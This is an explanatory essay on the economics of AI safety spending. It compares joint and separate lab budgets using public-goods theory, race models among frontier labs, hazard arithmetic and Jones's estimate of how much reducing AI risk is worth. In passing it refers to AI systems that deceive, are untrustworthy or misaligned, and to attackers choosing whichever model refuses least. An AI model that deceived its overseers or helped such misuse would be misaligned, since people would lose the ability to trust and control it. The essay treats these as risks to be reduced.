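# Coordinated and fragmented spending on AI safety: which buys more risk reduction?

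## Safety spending, shared risk and the cost of a unit of risk reduction

AI safety spending is the money, staff time or computing power ("compute") used to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, each decide how much to spend and on what. But if one lab lost control of a powerful system, the damage would reach its competitors and everyone else. Economists have therefore begun to ask whether separate safety budgets provide less protection than the same resources would under a joint programme or a single rule for all labs. Most of their answers come from economic models written in 2025 and 2026, whose inputs are assumptions because nobody has observed such a catastrophe.

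### What safety spending buys, and who decides

Some of the spending buys research findings, for instance in interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. The rest goes into work on particular products. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practices. Developers run evaluations, which are standard tests for dangerous skills such as helping with cyberattacks, and hire red teams to attack a system and find its weaknesses. They also add filters and monitoring to models in use, and pay for security, including access controls against misuse and data breaches. The report finds little evidence on how well these practices work outside the laboratory, which makes the cost of a unit of risk reduction hard to calculate.

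A published research finding can serve every lab, so two labs that solve the same research problem in secret are probably wasting money. Two labs that each red-team their own model are not, because a red-team exercise mostly informs the developer of the model it tests, and a rival with a different model needs its own.

Safety research has an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same resources, which can be large even when a lab's accounts show a modest safety budget. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its chips among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models stronger. The reference case assumes 45 percent for customers, 5 percent for safety and 50 percent for capability. Extra compute for safety must come from one of the other two uses. If it comes from customers, they lose services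 and new models arrive on the same dates. If it comes from capability research, new models arrive later, so safety knowledge has more time to build, but the world also spends more months exposed to the risk at each level of capability.

Labs choose most of the work done on their own models, partly because outsiders cannot access the strongest ones. Governments pay for research, run testing institutes and can set legal requirements. Philanthropic funders support researchers outside the labs.

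### From separate budgets to common rules

Under fragmented spending, each developer chooses its own safety budget and projects without agreement with the others. Under coordinated spending, developers or governments jointly decide how much to spend, what to spend it on, or what common rule the spending should follow. Most actual proposals fall between these extremes.

Sharing findings is the smallest step from fragmented towards coordinated spending, since every lab keeps its own budget. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of AI scientists, argues that some safety advances give a developer little competitive advantage. Rivals then have reason to share them, much as Boeing and Airbus share aviation safety information.

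In a joint fund, contributors pool some money and the labs keep their own programmes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched one called the Alignment Project in July 2025. Its backers include governments, charitable funders and competing companies, among them Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute put the first round of awards at over £27 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a compulsory variant, in which a law requiring labs to insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, would in effect make them partners in a safety research venture.

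Common minimum budgets go further because they set the least each lab must spend, though labs may still choose their own projects. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a minimum share of compute for safety research. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems, but that promise did not bind its competitors.

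Common speed limits restrict how fast labs may develop capabilities, whatever they spend on safety. A second paper by Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the common rule as a ceiling of this type, with every lab devoting the same share of compute to capability research. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no such limit. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms could keep to a safe pace without government enforcement. Speed limits impose costs on labs and customers through delay, and those costs belong in the comparison.

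Arrangements also differ in participation, meaning the share of developers or of the total risk that a commitment covers. Bengio and colleagues point out that coordination between countries can mean long negotiations, less room to try different regulations and some loss of sovereignty. A fair estimate of the cost of coordinated spending has to include these drawbacks.

### Externalities and public goods

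An externality is a cost or benefit of someone's action that falls on others, so that person doesn't take it into account. The economic appendix to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for analysts (EPA, 2024) uses the standard example of a factory whose smoke harms households downwind. The firm does not pay for the harm, so it produces more than it would if it did. In Gan's model, AI labs create an externality by speeding up. A catastrophe that starts at any lab wipes out what every lab stands to gain, but a lab that speeds up considers only the loss of its own stake. Labs that agreed on a joint pace would consider one another's losses but would still have no commercial reason to consider the public's, so Gan does not treat coordination among labs as the best outcome for society.

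A public good is something that everyone can use at once and nobody can easily be excluded from. A published method for detecting deception in AI models would qualify, because any lab could use it without taking anything away from the others. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues separate such knowledge from the resources that produce it. Chips, research money and skilled people are rival, meaning that one team's use leaves less for others. The knowledge often spreads even when its owner tries to withhold it for a time, which gives each lab a reason to free-ride by waiting for others to pay. Blomquist and colleagues also describe an exception, the "privileged group", whose members gain so much from a public good that they supply it whatever others contribute. They have states in mind, but a large enough lab might be in the same position, though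 how far that holds is an empirical question.

Some safety work doesn't fit the definition well. Certain safety methods also make models more capable, as Blomquist and colleagues note, and a developer or government may want to keep those methods private for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Hazard, and why the unit matters

To compare ways of spending, one needs a unit of risk. The models borrow theirs from reliability engineering, which grew out of the sums that nineteenth-century insurers did to price maritime and life policies. The hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency, likens it to a speedometer reading: it holds for this instant and may be different in the next. Hazard added up over a period is the cumulative hazard, H, and it gives the probability P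 of at least one catastrophe in that period:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to H = 0.12, which makes P about 11 percent. P is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

Hazards from different labs add, at least when the labs' accidents are independent, so H is convenient for measuring a shared risk. If three labs contribute equally to a total of H = 1.39, or P = 75 percent, each alone would carry a probability of about 37 percent. If one lab became perfectly safe and the others changed nothing, the total probability would fall only to about 60 percent.

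Engineers estimate hazards by counting failures, but there is no such count for AI catastrophes, so every value of H here is a model's input or output. The 75 percent figure is a judgment the AI Futures Project made for a worked example. It covers the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. Gan uses it as the upper end of a range and also reports results for 25 percent.

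How much a given achievement seems to be worth depends heavily on the starting level of risk. Suppose that a programme halves cumulative hazard at an invented price of $1 billion.

| P before | H before | P after H halves | Fall in P | Cost per percentage point of P | Cost per 0.01 of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.39 | 50% | 25 points | $40 million | $14 million |
| 25% | 0.29 | 13.4% | 11.6 points | $86 million | $70 million |

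The same proportional success looks about twice as expensive in the safer world when measured in percentage points, and nearly five times as expensive when measured in hazard. A fixed cut in hazard, by contrast, removes more percentage points of risk in the safer world. Lowering H by 0.1 reduces P from 75 to about 72.4 percent, a drop of 2.6 points, but from 25 to about 17.1 percent, a drop of 7.9. The drop is smaller when the danger is very high because slightly reducing the hazard from one source still leaves the world exposed to the rest.

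Cost per unit of risk reduction therefore means spending divided by the reduction it causes in either cumulative hazard or the probability of catastrophe. A cost figure is hard to use if readers can't tell which of the two it is based on. The reduction should also be net of the offset, which is the part of a safety gain that labs lose if they respond to it by developing faster.

### Dearer units and too few units

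Average cost is total spending divided by the total fall in risk. Marginal cost is the cost of the next unit, and for most goods it rises as buyers use up the easy options. The difference matters here because people tend to confuse two complaints about fragmented spending, that it makes each unit of risk reduction more expensive and that it leads labs to buy too few units. EPA separates these two problems for the economy in general, noting that an economy can produce things by the cheapest method without producing the right things.

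Duplicated research raises the cost of each unit of risk reduction. If three labs each spend $100 million on the same discovery and keep it to themselves, the industry pays $300 million for the same risk reduction it could have had for $100 million if one lab had made the discovery and published it. Research is especially prone to this because most of its cost comes before the result is first used. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites spillover benefits and fixed upfront costs as reasons to suspect that exploratory safety research is undersupplied.

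Labs can also buy too little risk reduction even when they don't duplicate each other's work. For example, three hypothetical projects might each cost $100 million and protect against accidents at every lab. Project A would lower cumulative hazard by 0.10, project B by 0.05 and project C by 0.02, so a cut of 0.01 would cost $10 million through A, $20 million through B and $50 million through C. If each of three labs valued a cut of 0.01 at $12 million, a lab deciding alone would pay for A, unless it waited for a rival to do so, but not for B or C. Together, the labs would value the same cut at $36 million, so they would also pay for B.

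In this example the fragmented industry has the lower average cost, $10 million for each 0.01 reduction in hazard against about $13 million for the coordinated one, because it has bought only the cheapest reductions. Its next unit would still be cheap, and the total risk stays higher than the labs would jointly choose. A low average cost is therefore poor evidence that separate spending works well, and a cheap next unit can be a sign that labs are spending too little on safety.

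Several of the economic models deal with how much is spent on safety and only slightly with how much risk reduction each dollar buys. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn study firms that divide scarce resources between safety and speed in a race to artificial general intelligence, a system able to do a wide range of cognitive work. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and the risk rises. As the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains, a catastrophe hurts every firm in the model whoever causes it, but only the winner gains from being first. This result can hold even if a dollar of safety work reduces risk by as much as before.

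Separate decisions do not always lead to too little safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. The provider may underinvest because it does not collect the full value of its safety work, while competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. The model covers everyday risks such as misinformation and toxic output, which customers may notice and pay to avoid. It is less clear that they would pay one supplier to make a catastrophe slightly less likely for the whole world.

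Duplicated research and low safety budgets need different remedies. Publishing findings would reduce duplication, but budgets might stay as small as before, or shrink if labs waited for one another's results. A minimum budget would raise spending, but several labs could end up paying for the same experiment.

There are three positions in this debate. The first is that separate spending is wasteful, because rivals repeat one another's work and each spends less than they would collectively want. The second is that the total matters more than who coordinates it. Supporters of this view can cite *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), whose model justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year in most of the scenarios considered. The third is that separate programmes are valuable in themselves, since labs that work differently may catch different mistakes.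 In the model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a race to deploy too early is also more likely when technologies are similar.

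## The case that separate spending costs more

Critics who call separate spending wasteful point to several mechanisms. Only some of these raise the cost of a unit of risk reduction, and some have much more evidence behind them than others.

### Paying several times for one finding

Three labs that all pay for the same finding triple its cost, but their total bill usually rises by less, because only part of a safety budget goes on findings that would serve every lab. Suppose n labs have equal budgets, a fraction f of each budget goes on such findings, and every lab duplicates all of them. Compared with an industry in which one lab does the common work for everyone, total spending is higher by a factor of

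n / (n − (n − 1)f)

For three labs, the factor is 3 if f is 1, 1.5 if f is one half, and about 1.15 if f is one fifth. The number of labs matters less than what they work on. With f at one fifth, the excess stays below 25 percent however many labs there are.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* distinguishes basic research from refining established techniques. It describes the sciences of controlling untrustworthy AI systems and testing AI for dangerous capabilities as at most about a year old. In fields that young, every lab probably faces many of the same basic questions, which would make f high. But this argument rests on the general economics of research, not on a count of experiments that labs have repeated, so any value of f is a guess.

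Duplication and free-riding are both losses from separate spending, but they partly exclude each other. Other labs have to pay to reproduce a finding that is kept secret, but if a lab publishes, they have a reason to wait for its next result. A single finding can hardly cause both losses in full, so adding them together counts some of the damage twice. Supporters of joint spending can fairly reply that separate spending leads to one loss or the other. In a joint programme, contributors pay before the result exists and all of them receive it, so nobody needs to repeat the work or gains by waiting. Some repetition is also useful, to check results or to try several approaches, and only the rest counts as waste.

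### Risk reduction at the wrong lab

Separate budgets can waste money even if no two labs run the same experiment. Hazards from different labs add together, so removing one unit of hazard benefits the outside world equally at lab A or lab B, but the cost may be quite different. Suppose that removing q units costs q² at lab A and 4q² at lab B, and that the aim is to remove 10 units in total.

| Units at A and B | Cost at A | Cost at B | Total cost | Marginal cost at A | Marginal cost at B |
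|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 25 | 100 | 125 | 10 | 40 |
| 8 and 2 | 64 | 16 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 and 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 0 |

The equal split costs 56 percent more than the cheapest one. Moving effort from B to A lowers the total cost until the next unit would cost the same at both. Moving everything to A goes past that point, because A's costs also rise as it takes on more work.

Labs that decide alone would not necessarily split the work equally. Each buys reductions until the next one costs more than it is worth to that lab. If A and B valued a unit equally, they would stop at the same marginal cost and divide the work four to one, which is the cheapest division, though the total might be far too small. The equal split appears when B values a unit at 40 and A values it at 10. Separate spending therefore costs more through this mechanism only if the labs care about the danger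 to different degrees. The more careful lab then pays for its last, expensive precautions while its less careful rival leaves cheap ones unbought.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models computer systems whose reliability depends on the work of several people. In the model, each person's effort has a constant cost per unit, and the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work while the rest free-ride. That person may not be the one who could do it most cheaply. If a unit of effort costs one lab $1 million and another $2 million, but the second lab has four times as much to lose, the second lab has the higher ratio and does all the work at twice what it would cost the first.

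Coordination doesn't automatically lower the total cost. A common rule that required five units from each lab would still cost 125. To bring the total down to 80, the labs would have to agree that A does most of the reduction, perhaps with B paying part of the cost, and someone would have to know both cost curves. B would also have a motive to exaggerate its costs. The curves here are invented, and for real labs it would be hard even to define a unit of hazard reduction.

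### The sum, the best effort and the weakest effort

Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two rules. Under "best shot", only the largest contribution counts, as when several teams look for one cure. Under "weakest link", only the smallest counts, as with a chain or a sea wall with a low stretch.

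The economist Scott Barrett wrote about the undersupply of goods that cross borders in a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Expert Paper Series Seven* (2006). All three rules have familiar international examples. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, published in *Resources*, explains that one huge project could protect the planet from an asteroid, whereas climate policy depends on the total effort of all countries. Eradicating a disease requires every country to succeed. Polio persists partly because the virus survives in trouble spots such as the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan.

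Varian put the rules into a common form. Lab i chooses an effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit and gains vᵢ if the system works. The probability P that it works depends on the combined effort F, so with two labs the expected payoff of lab i is

P(F(x₁, x₂)) · vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

where F is the sum, the maximum or the minimum of the efforts. To see what follows, take three identical labs that each value success at ten times the cost of a unit of effort, and let the probability of failure be e^(−F). These numbers are only an illustration.

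| Rule | Effort if labs decide separately | Total cost | Failure | Effort if labs decide jointly | Total cost | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum or best effort | 2.3 in all | 2.3 | 10% | 3.4 in all | 3.4 | 3.3% |
| Weakest effort | 2.3 at each lab | 6.9 | 10% | 2.3 at each lab | 6.9 | 10% |

Under the sum rule, labs acting alone spend too little because each counts only its own gain. If more labs joined, their total spending would stay at 2.3, while the total that is best for them jointly would keep rising. The best-effort rule gives the same figures if the labs settle which of them will pay. If they don't, all three may pay, duplicating the work, or each may wait for another to pay.

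In the weakest-effort row, separate decisions do no harm, even though safety is three times as expensive. Every lab has to pay for any improvement, so a lab comparing its own cost with its own gain reaches the same answer as the joint comparison. However, Varian notes that the labs can also get stuck at any lower level, since no lab gains by exceeding the others. When labs differ, the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for all, and that ratio is likely to be lower when there are more labs.

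Hirshleifer found that the shortfall was smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the sum, and larger under best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) then tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* with people who contributed in turn, and free-riding followed the predicted order. A laboratory game is very different from a frontier lab's budget, but the ordering does at least hold for real people and not only in theory.

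Blomquist and colleagues apply all three rules to AI safety. They treat breakthroughs in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, as a best-shot problem. Shared standards for assessing safety depend on the sum of all efforts, and basic monitoring is a weakest-link problem because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Most research seems to fit the best-shot or sum rule, since one good result can serve all labs and smaller results build on one another.

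Safeguards in use are harder to classify. If hazards add, every lab's precautions reduce the total risk, though people often treat safeguards as a weakest-link problem. Suppose two careful labs each have a cumulative hazard of 0.02 and a careless lab has 0.40, for a total risk of about 36 percent. Perfect safety at both careful labs would cut the risk only to 33 percent, whereas halving the careless lab's hazard would cut it to 21 percent. The weakest-link rule is a fair approximation when one lab is much more dangerous than the rest. It holds more exactly for misuse, because an attacker who wants help with a weapon can pick whichever model refuses least.

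Joint spending therefore has its best chance of lowering costs in research. Each lab has to install and run its own safeguards whatever the others do, so a joint programme saves little on them directly. It would help mainly by raising the weakest lab's standard. Varian's results on liability are consistent with this. When the weakest effort determines the outcome, making each party pay for the harm isn't generally enough, and courts need a standard of due care that everyone must meet. Shared research could still make safeguards cheaper indirectly, if it gave the careless lab a method it would never have paid to develop.

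### How far safety methods already travel

If findings already pass freely between labs, a joint programme has less duplication to remove. Blomquist and colleagues expect safety knowledge to spread because researchers in the field routinely post open preprints and share code, but they offer no data on how quickly or completely methods spread.

The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that firms have refined it extensively and that it remains central to their most advanced systems. Methods derived from it include Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which written principles replace much of the human feedback, and OpenAI's deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about safety rules before it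 answers. Several competitors have thus used the same published idea, and each paid to develop its own version.

But this method also made chatbots far more pleasant to use, so rivals had a commercial reason to copy it. The same article argues that labs will work hard on faults that customers notice, such as invented facts, and neglect rare catastrophes because preventing them wins little business. Competitors might not adopt a published technique for years if all it does is make a catastrophe less likely. The spread of reinforcement learning from human feedback is good evidence that labs can adopt one another's methods, but much weaker evidence that they will adopt methods that bring no sales.

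In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their findings. The results concerned particular models and will have dated quickly. But the tests could evidently be used on another company's systems, which suggests that companies could share the cost of designing tests, even though every new model needs a fresh run. A single exchange between two companies isn't enough to estimate how much money that would save.

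Labs may keep a safety method private if it also makes models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues list safety work that can be separated fairly cleanly from improving capabilities: tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident response procedures, audit tools and shutdown mechanisms. Alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable systems are harder to separate. Much of the expensive basic research is in this second group, so labs may be least willing to share the findings that cost the most to duplicate.

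### Safety as a global public good

The argument for joint spending applies to the labs and also to the many people who have no stake in any AI company. In September 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice called on governments to recognise AI safety as a global public good. Gardels printed their recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They include a series of independent funds for research on safety and on verification, which means methods for one party to check another's claims. States, philanthropists and companies would pay into the funds, which would eventually reach a third of spending on AI research and development.

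The economic logic is the same as for labs that ignore one another's gains, except that the gains of many more people are ignored. The hypothetical project lowers hazard by 0.01 for every $50 million spent. Three labs that together value that reduction at $36 million would not fund it. If everyone else valued it at even $14 million, the project would be worth funding. This is a case for buying more risk reduction, since adding payers does not lower the project's cost. The funds might also lower the price of risk reduction by paying once for findings that labs would otherwise duplicate, but the Venice statement's figure of one third is not based on any estimate of such savings.

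*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which 70 percent thought that safety research deserved more priority than it had, up from 68 percent the year before. The answers concern the total amount of safety research, not whether a joint fund would spend the money better than the labs do.

Blomquist and colleagues are themselves wary of calling AI safety a public good. If everyone is responsible for safety, the few companies and states that create most of the danger may feel less responsible. Companies that expect to give their findings away may also invest less in producing them. Blomquist and colleagues add that international agreements waste time and resources on measures that a single organisation could carry out well enough alone. That seems right, and it favours coordinating on research with wide benefits rather than on everything labelled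 "safety".

### More firms, more speed

The mechanisms so far take the pace of development as given, but in the race modeled by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that spends more on safety reaches AGI later. In their model, dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms raises total speed, and with it the conditional risk, which is the probability of catastrophe given that somebody reaches AGI.

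A much simpler game than theirs shows why. Suppose that a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed, and that the risk of catastrophe equals the fraction of its resources that the winner put into speed. The winner gains 1 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 1 if there is. When n identical firms each make their best choice given what the others do, each puts (n − 1)/(3n − 1) of its resources into speed, so this fraction is also the risk of catastrophe.

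| Firms | Resources put into speed | Risk of catastrophe | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | +0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | 29% | −0.14 |
| 10 | 31% | 31% | −0.24 |

A firm that speeds up takes some of its rivals' chance of winning, while everyone shares the added danger. If the firms are evenly matched, a firm's rivals hold half the chance of winning when there are two firms and nine tenths when there are ten, so each firm has more to gain from speeding up when there are more firms.

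The payoff reaches zero at three firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical market size in their model. In markets below that size, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI, while in larger markets they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. The figure of three in this game comes from made-up payoffs, so it doesn't show how many real labs would be too many.

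A firm may stay in a race it expects to lose from because quitting alone would leave it worse off. In the game, each of five firms expects a payoff of −0.14. If one left and the other four carried on, it would still face a 27 percent risk of catastrophe but could no longer win the prize, so its payoff would drop to −0.27. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists behind the model, gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches. On this account, AI executives who warn of disaster while hurrying towards it, or who call for rules that would bind their own companies, may be sincere.

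Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on conditional risk depends on the number of firms. The risk falls in a market below the critical size, because firms use part of the extra resources for safety, and rises in a more crowded one. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the conditional risk in an industry with few competitors. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

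Consolidation helps in this model by removing rivals to outrun. A cautious public project adds a competitor but can also help if it really puts safety ahead of speed. UChicago Harris explains that such a project offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to slow down. A private firm that convincingly committed itself to caution would influence its rivals similarly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim these benefits only for some environments. Merging labs would also reduce the variety of approaches to safety, a drawback outside the model.

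Most of this argument concerns how much firms spend on safety. In the simple game, the share of resources devoted to safety falls from 80 percent with two firms to 69 percent with ten. Separate spending also raises the cost of risk reduction indirectly, because only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Whatever the other firms spent on securing their own systems protects nobody unless they published the work.

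The model's most questionable assumption is that the pool of resources is fixed. This suits a comparison between one large project and several small ones that use the same chips and staff. In practice, a new lab usually brings its own investors, so its entry enlarges the pool as well as dividing it. The model also cannot show whether labs would respond to a safety breakthrough by speeding up further, a possibility that Gan's race model covers.

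### A lab that counts only its own ruin

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) explains why the size of a catastrophe might not restrain a lab, even though the lab would perish with everyone else. The model has two players, and Tan is thinking mainly of the United States and China, but he argues that the central result also holds for more players, including companies.

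The first to deploy AGI pays an investment cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the players divide its value V, of which the follower receives a share S. Otherwise both suffer a loss D. Their expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss (1 − π)D is in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. A player who believes the rival is about to deploy anyway will therefore go first at the same value of V whether the possible disaster is moderate or total. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

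The table gives the lowest V at which deployment looks worthwhile under three ways of deciding. It assumes the winner takes everything (S = 0), the chance of safety is 80 percent, and the investment costs 10. The numbers are again invented.

| Basis of the decision | Lowest V if D = 100 | Lowest V if D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in before the rival | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The player's own gains and losses, including its own ruin | 37.5 | 62.5 |
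| The gains and losses of both players together | 62.5 | 112.5 |

The middle row describes a lab that deploys only if its own expected gain exceeds its own expected loss, which is more responsible than the race allows. The lab still deploys too early because it counts only its own loss of D, while the other player would also lose D, making the full loss 2D. With more players, the lab ignores a larger share of the loss. Even the bottom row leaves out the public, so a threshold that took everyone into account would be higher still.

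If a lab believes its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's, it has an extra reason to go first, worth D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. Tan calls this the saviour premium. With D at 100 and a lab that rates its own chance of safety at 80 percent and its rival's at 70, the premium is 10. That cancels the whole investment cost, so the lab would deploy at any positive V. Labs with separate safety programmes may well form flattering views of their own work. Joint testing could narrow the gap between their estimates, a benefit that a count of duplicated experiments would not include.

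Tan considers two remedies. A regulator could require a deposit that the leader forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. Closing the gap completely would take a deposit of 2D. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much when the potential harm is global ruin, but smaller deposits would still discourage haste. The players could also agree in advance to share the prize. With the numbers above and D at 100, guaranteeing the follower 40 percent of the prize would raise the threshold for going first from 12.5 to 62.5, the level that is best for the two players jointly.

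The cancellation depends on a player assuming the rival will deploy. If each believed its own restraint would lead the other to wait, restraint would lower the risk and D would matter again. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players choose whether to race at all and can settle on cooperation if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. Which model fits better depends on how far the race has gone and whether each side can see what the other is doing.

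Early deployment leaves less time for safety research, which has diminishing returns in Tan's model. If the chance of misalignment falls by about 39 percent a year, the first year of research removes 39 percentage points of risk, the second 24 and the third 14. A lab that deploys after one year spends less time per point of risk removed than if it had waited, but it leaves the world with a 61 percent chance of disaster, compared with 22 percent after three years.

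## The case that the amount spent matters more than who coordinates it

Ending duplication has a limited benefit. If three labs each spend half of their safety budgets on the same findings, an agreement that removed every repeated experiment would achieve about as much as raising their budgets by half. That would be a big improvement if labs already spent roughly the right amount. If they spent a tenth of the right amount, most of the shortfall would remain, and anyone with money for safety would do better to spend it than to wait for an agreement. The argument depends on how large the right amount is.

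### What avoiding the risk is worth

Jones compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in lost economic activity to limit a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as high. Jones doesn't rely heavily on the comparison, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount to give up.

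His main calculation uses the value that US agencies place on an average American's life when they set safety policy, around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. People could spread the cost over the ten or twenty years before the danger arrives, at 5 to 10 percent of income a year. The calculation includes only people alive today, so giving weight to future generations would raise the amount.

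A 1 percent risk is well below many AI researchers' estimates. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. However, *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that this line of work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining what incentives it would have to do so.

### From the value of safety to a budget

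The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk. The right budget also depends on how much risk the money removes, and for that Jones builds a small model. One representative person has income y and spends x of it on safety. At the end of the period a catastrophe happens with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV

where u is the satisfaction from consumption, V is the value of the life that remains once the danger has passed, and β is a discount for the wait. At the best x, the last dollar spent on safety is worth exactly as much as the consumption it replaces. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this condition becomes

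s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With values Jones considers cautious, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, so s is about 1.8 percent of GDP.

For the full model he needs a formula for the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The starting risk δ₀ is 1 percent in the baseline, and φ, the share of it that money can remove, is one half. Nobody has data on α, the effectiveness of spending, so Jones assumes that spending an entire year's GDP on the problem would eliminate half of the removable risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Returns diminish, and at that level of spending another unit of risk reduction costs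 three times as much as the first.

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The starting risk, for example, ranged from 0 to 2 percent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the runs, zero in 33.1 percent, and in between in only 1.8 percent. It was zero when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When Jones let the starting risk go as high as 10 percent, the best level was at least 1 percent of GDP in 86.5 percent of the runs.

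These results have a problem, at least in the March 2025 version of the model, because the spending exceeds its benefit. Spending 15.8 percent of $85,000 for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. Removing the entire 1 percent risk would be worth only $100,000, and this programme removes a third of it. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model counts ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost.

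Counting all ten years of cost makes safety ten times as expensive. With a starting risk of 1 percent, even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget would be zero, as it would be in most of the main simulations. Spending is worth its cost only above a starting risk of about 2.4 percent. The 15.8 percent figure assumes a starting risk of 10 percent, and a risk of 5 percent would justify spending 8.3 percent of GDP. Jones's conclusion therefore holds for anyone who accepts the survey medians and his guess about effectiveness, but not at the 1 percent risk he presents as conservative.

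For those who do accept them, the shortfall is enormous. One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year. Gan reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and the company estimated that safety used about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of that year. Even if all of its compute had gone to research, 6 percent of the cost would be only about $1.3 billion a year. Staff and other labs would add to this, but would hardly bring the industry near $290 billion. No plausible saving from shared research would close a gap of that size.

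### One payer who receives all the benefit

Jones's model has a single decision-maker who pays for safety and receives all the benefits, so it cannot measure the effect of fragmentation. Its numbers still give a rough idea of how serious fragmentation could be. With a starting risk of 10 percent and the costs counted in full, the first dollar spent on safety is worth about four dollars to the whole population. Suppose the population were split into five equal groups, each deciding alone and counting only its own members' lives. Each group would get less than a dollar of benefit from its first dollar, so none would spend anything, although if they decided together they would want to spend 15.8 percent of their income.

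The amount spent can depend on how spending is coordinated. A large total may be worth paying even if some of it funds repeated work, but somebody has to be willing to pay it. Jones acknowledges that the labs' actions have huge externalities and ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run AI, to fund safety research. Such a tax would be a simple form of coordinated spending that would raise the total without requiring the labs to agree on projects.

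### Customers or capability research

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks whether the compute for extra safety work should come from customers or from capability research. Gan considers a regulator who controls how one lab divides its chips during an 18-month takeoff period, in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the top human experts. The regulator wants to minimize cumulative hazard, but may not reduce the services customers would otherwise have received in that period by more than 11.5 percent, or about two months' worth, or delay any capability by more than 12 months.

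Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard at any moment by e^(−S). Adding about 0.69 to S therefore halves the hazard from then on. In the baseline, half of the learning happens without dedicated compute. The other half has diminishing returns, and the lab must quadruple safety's share of compute to double it.

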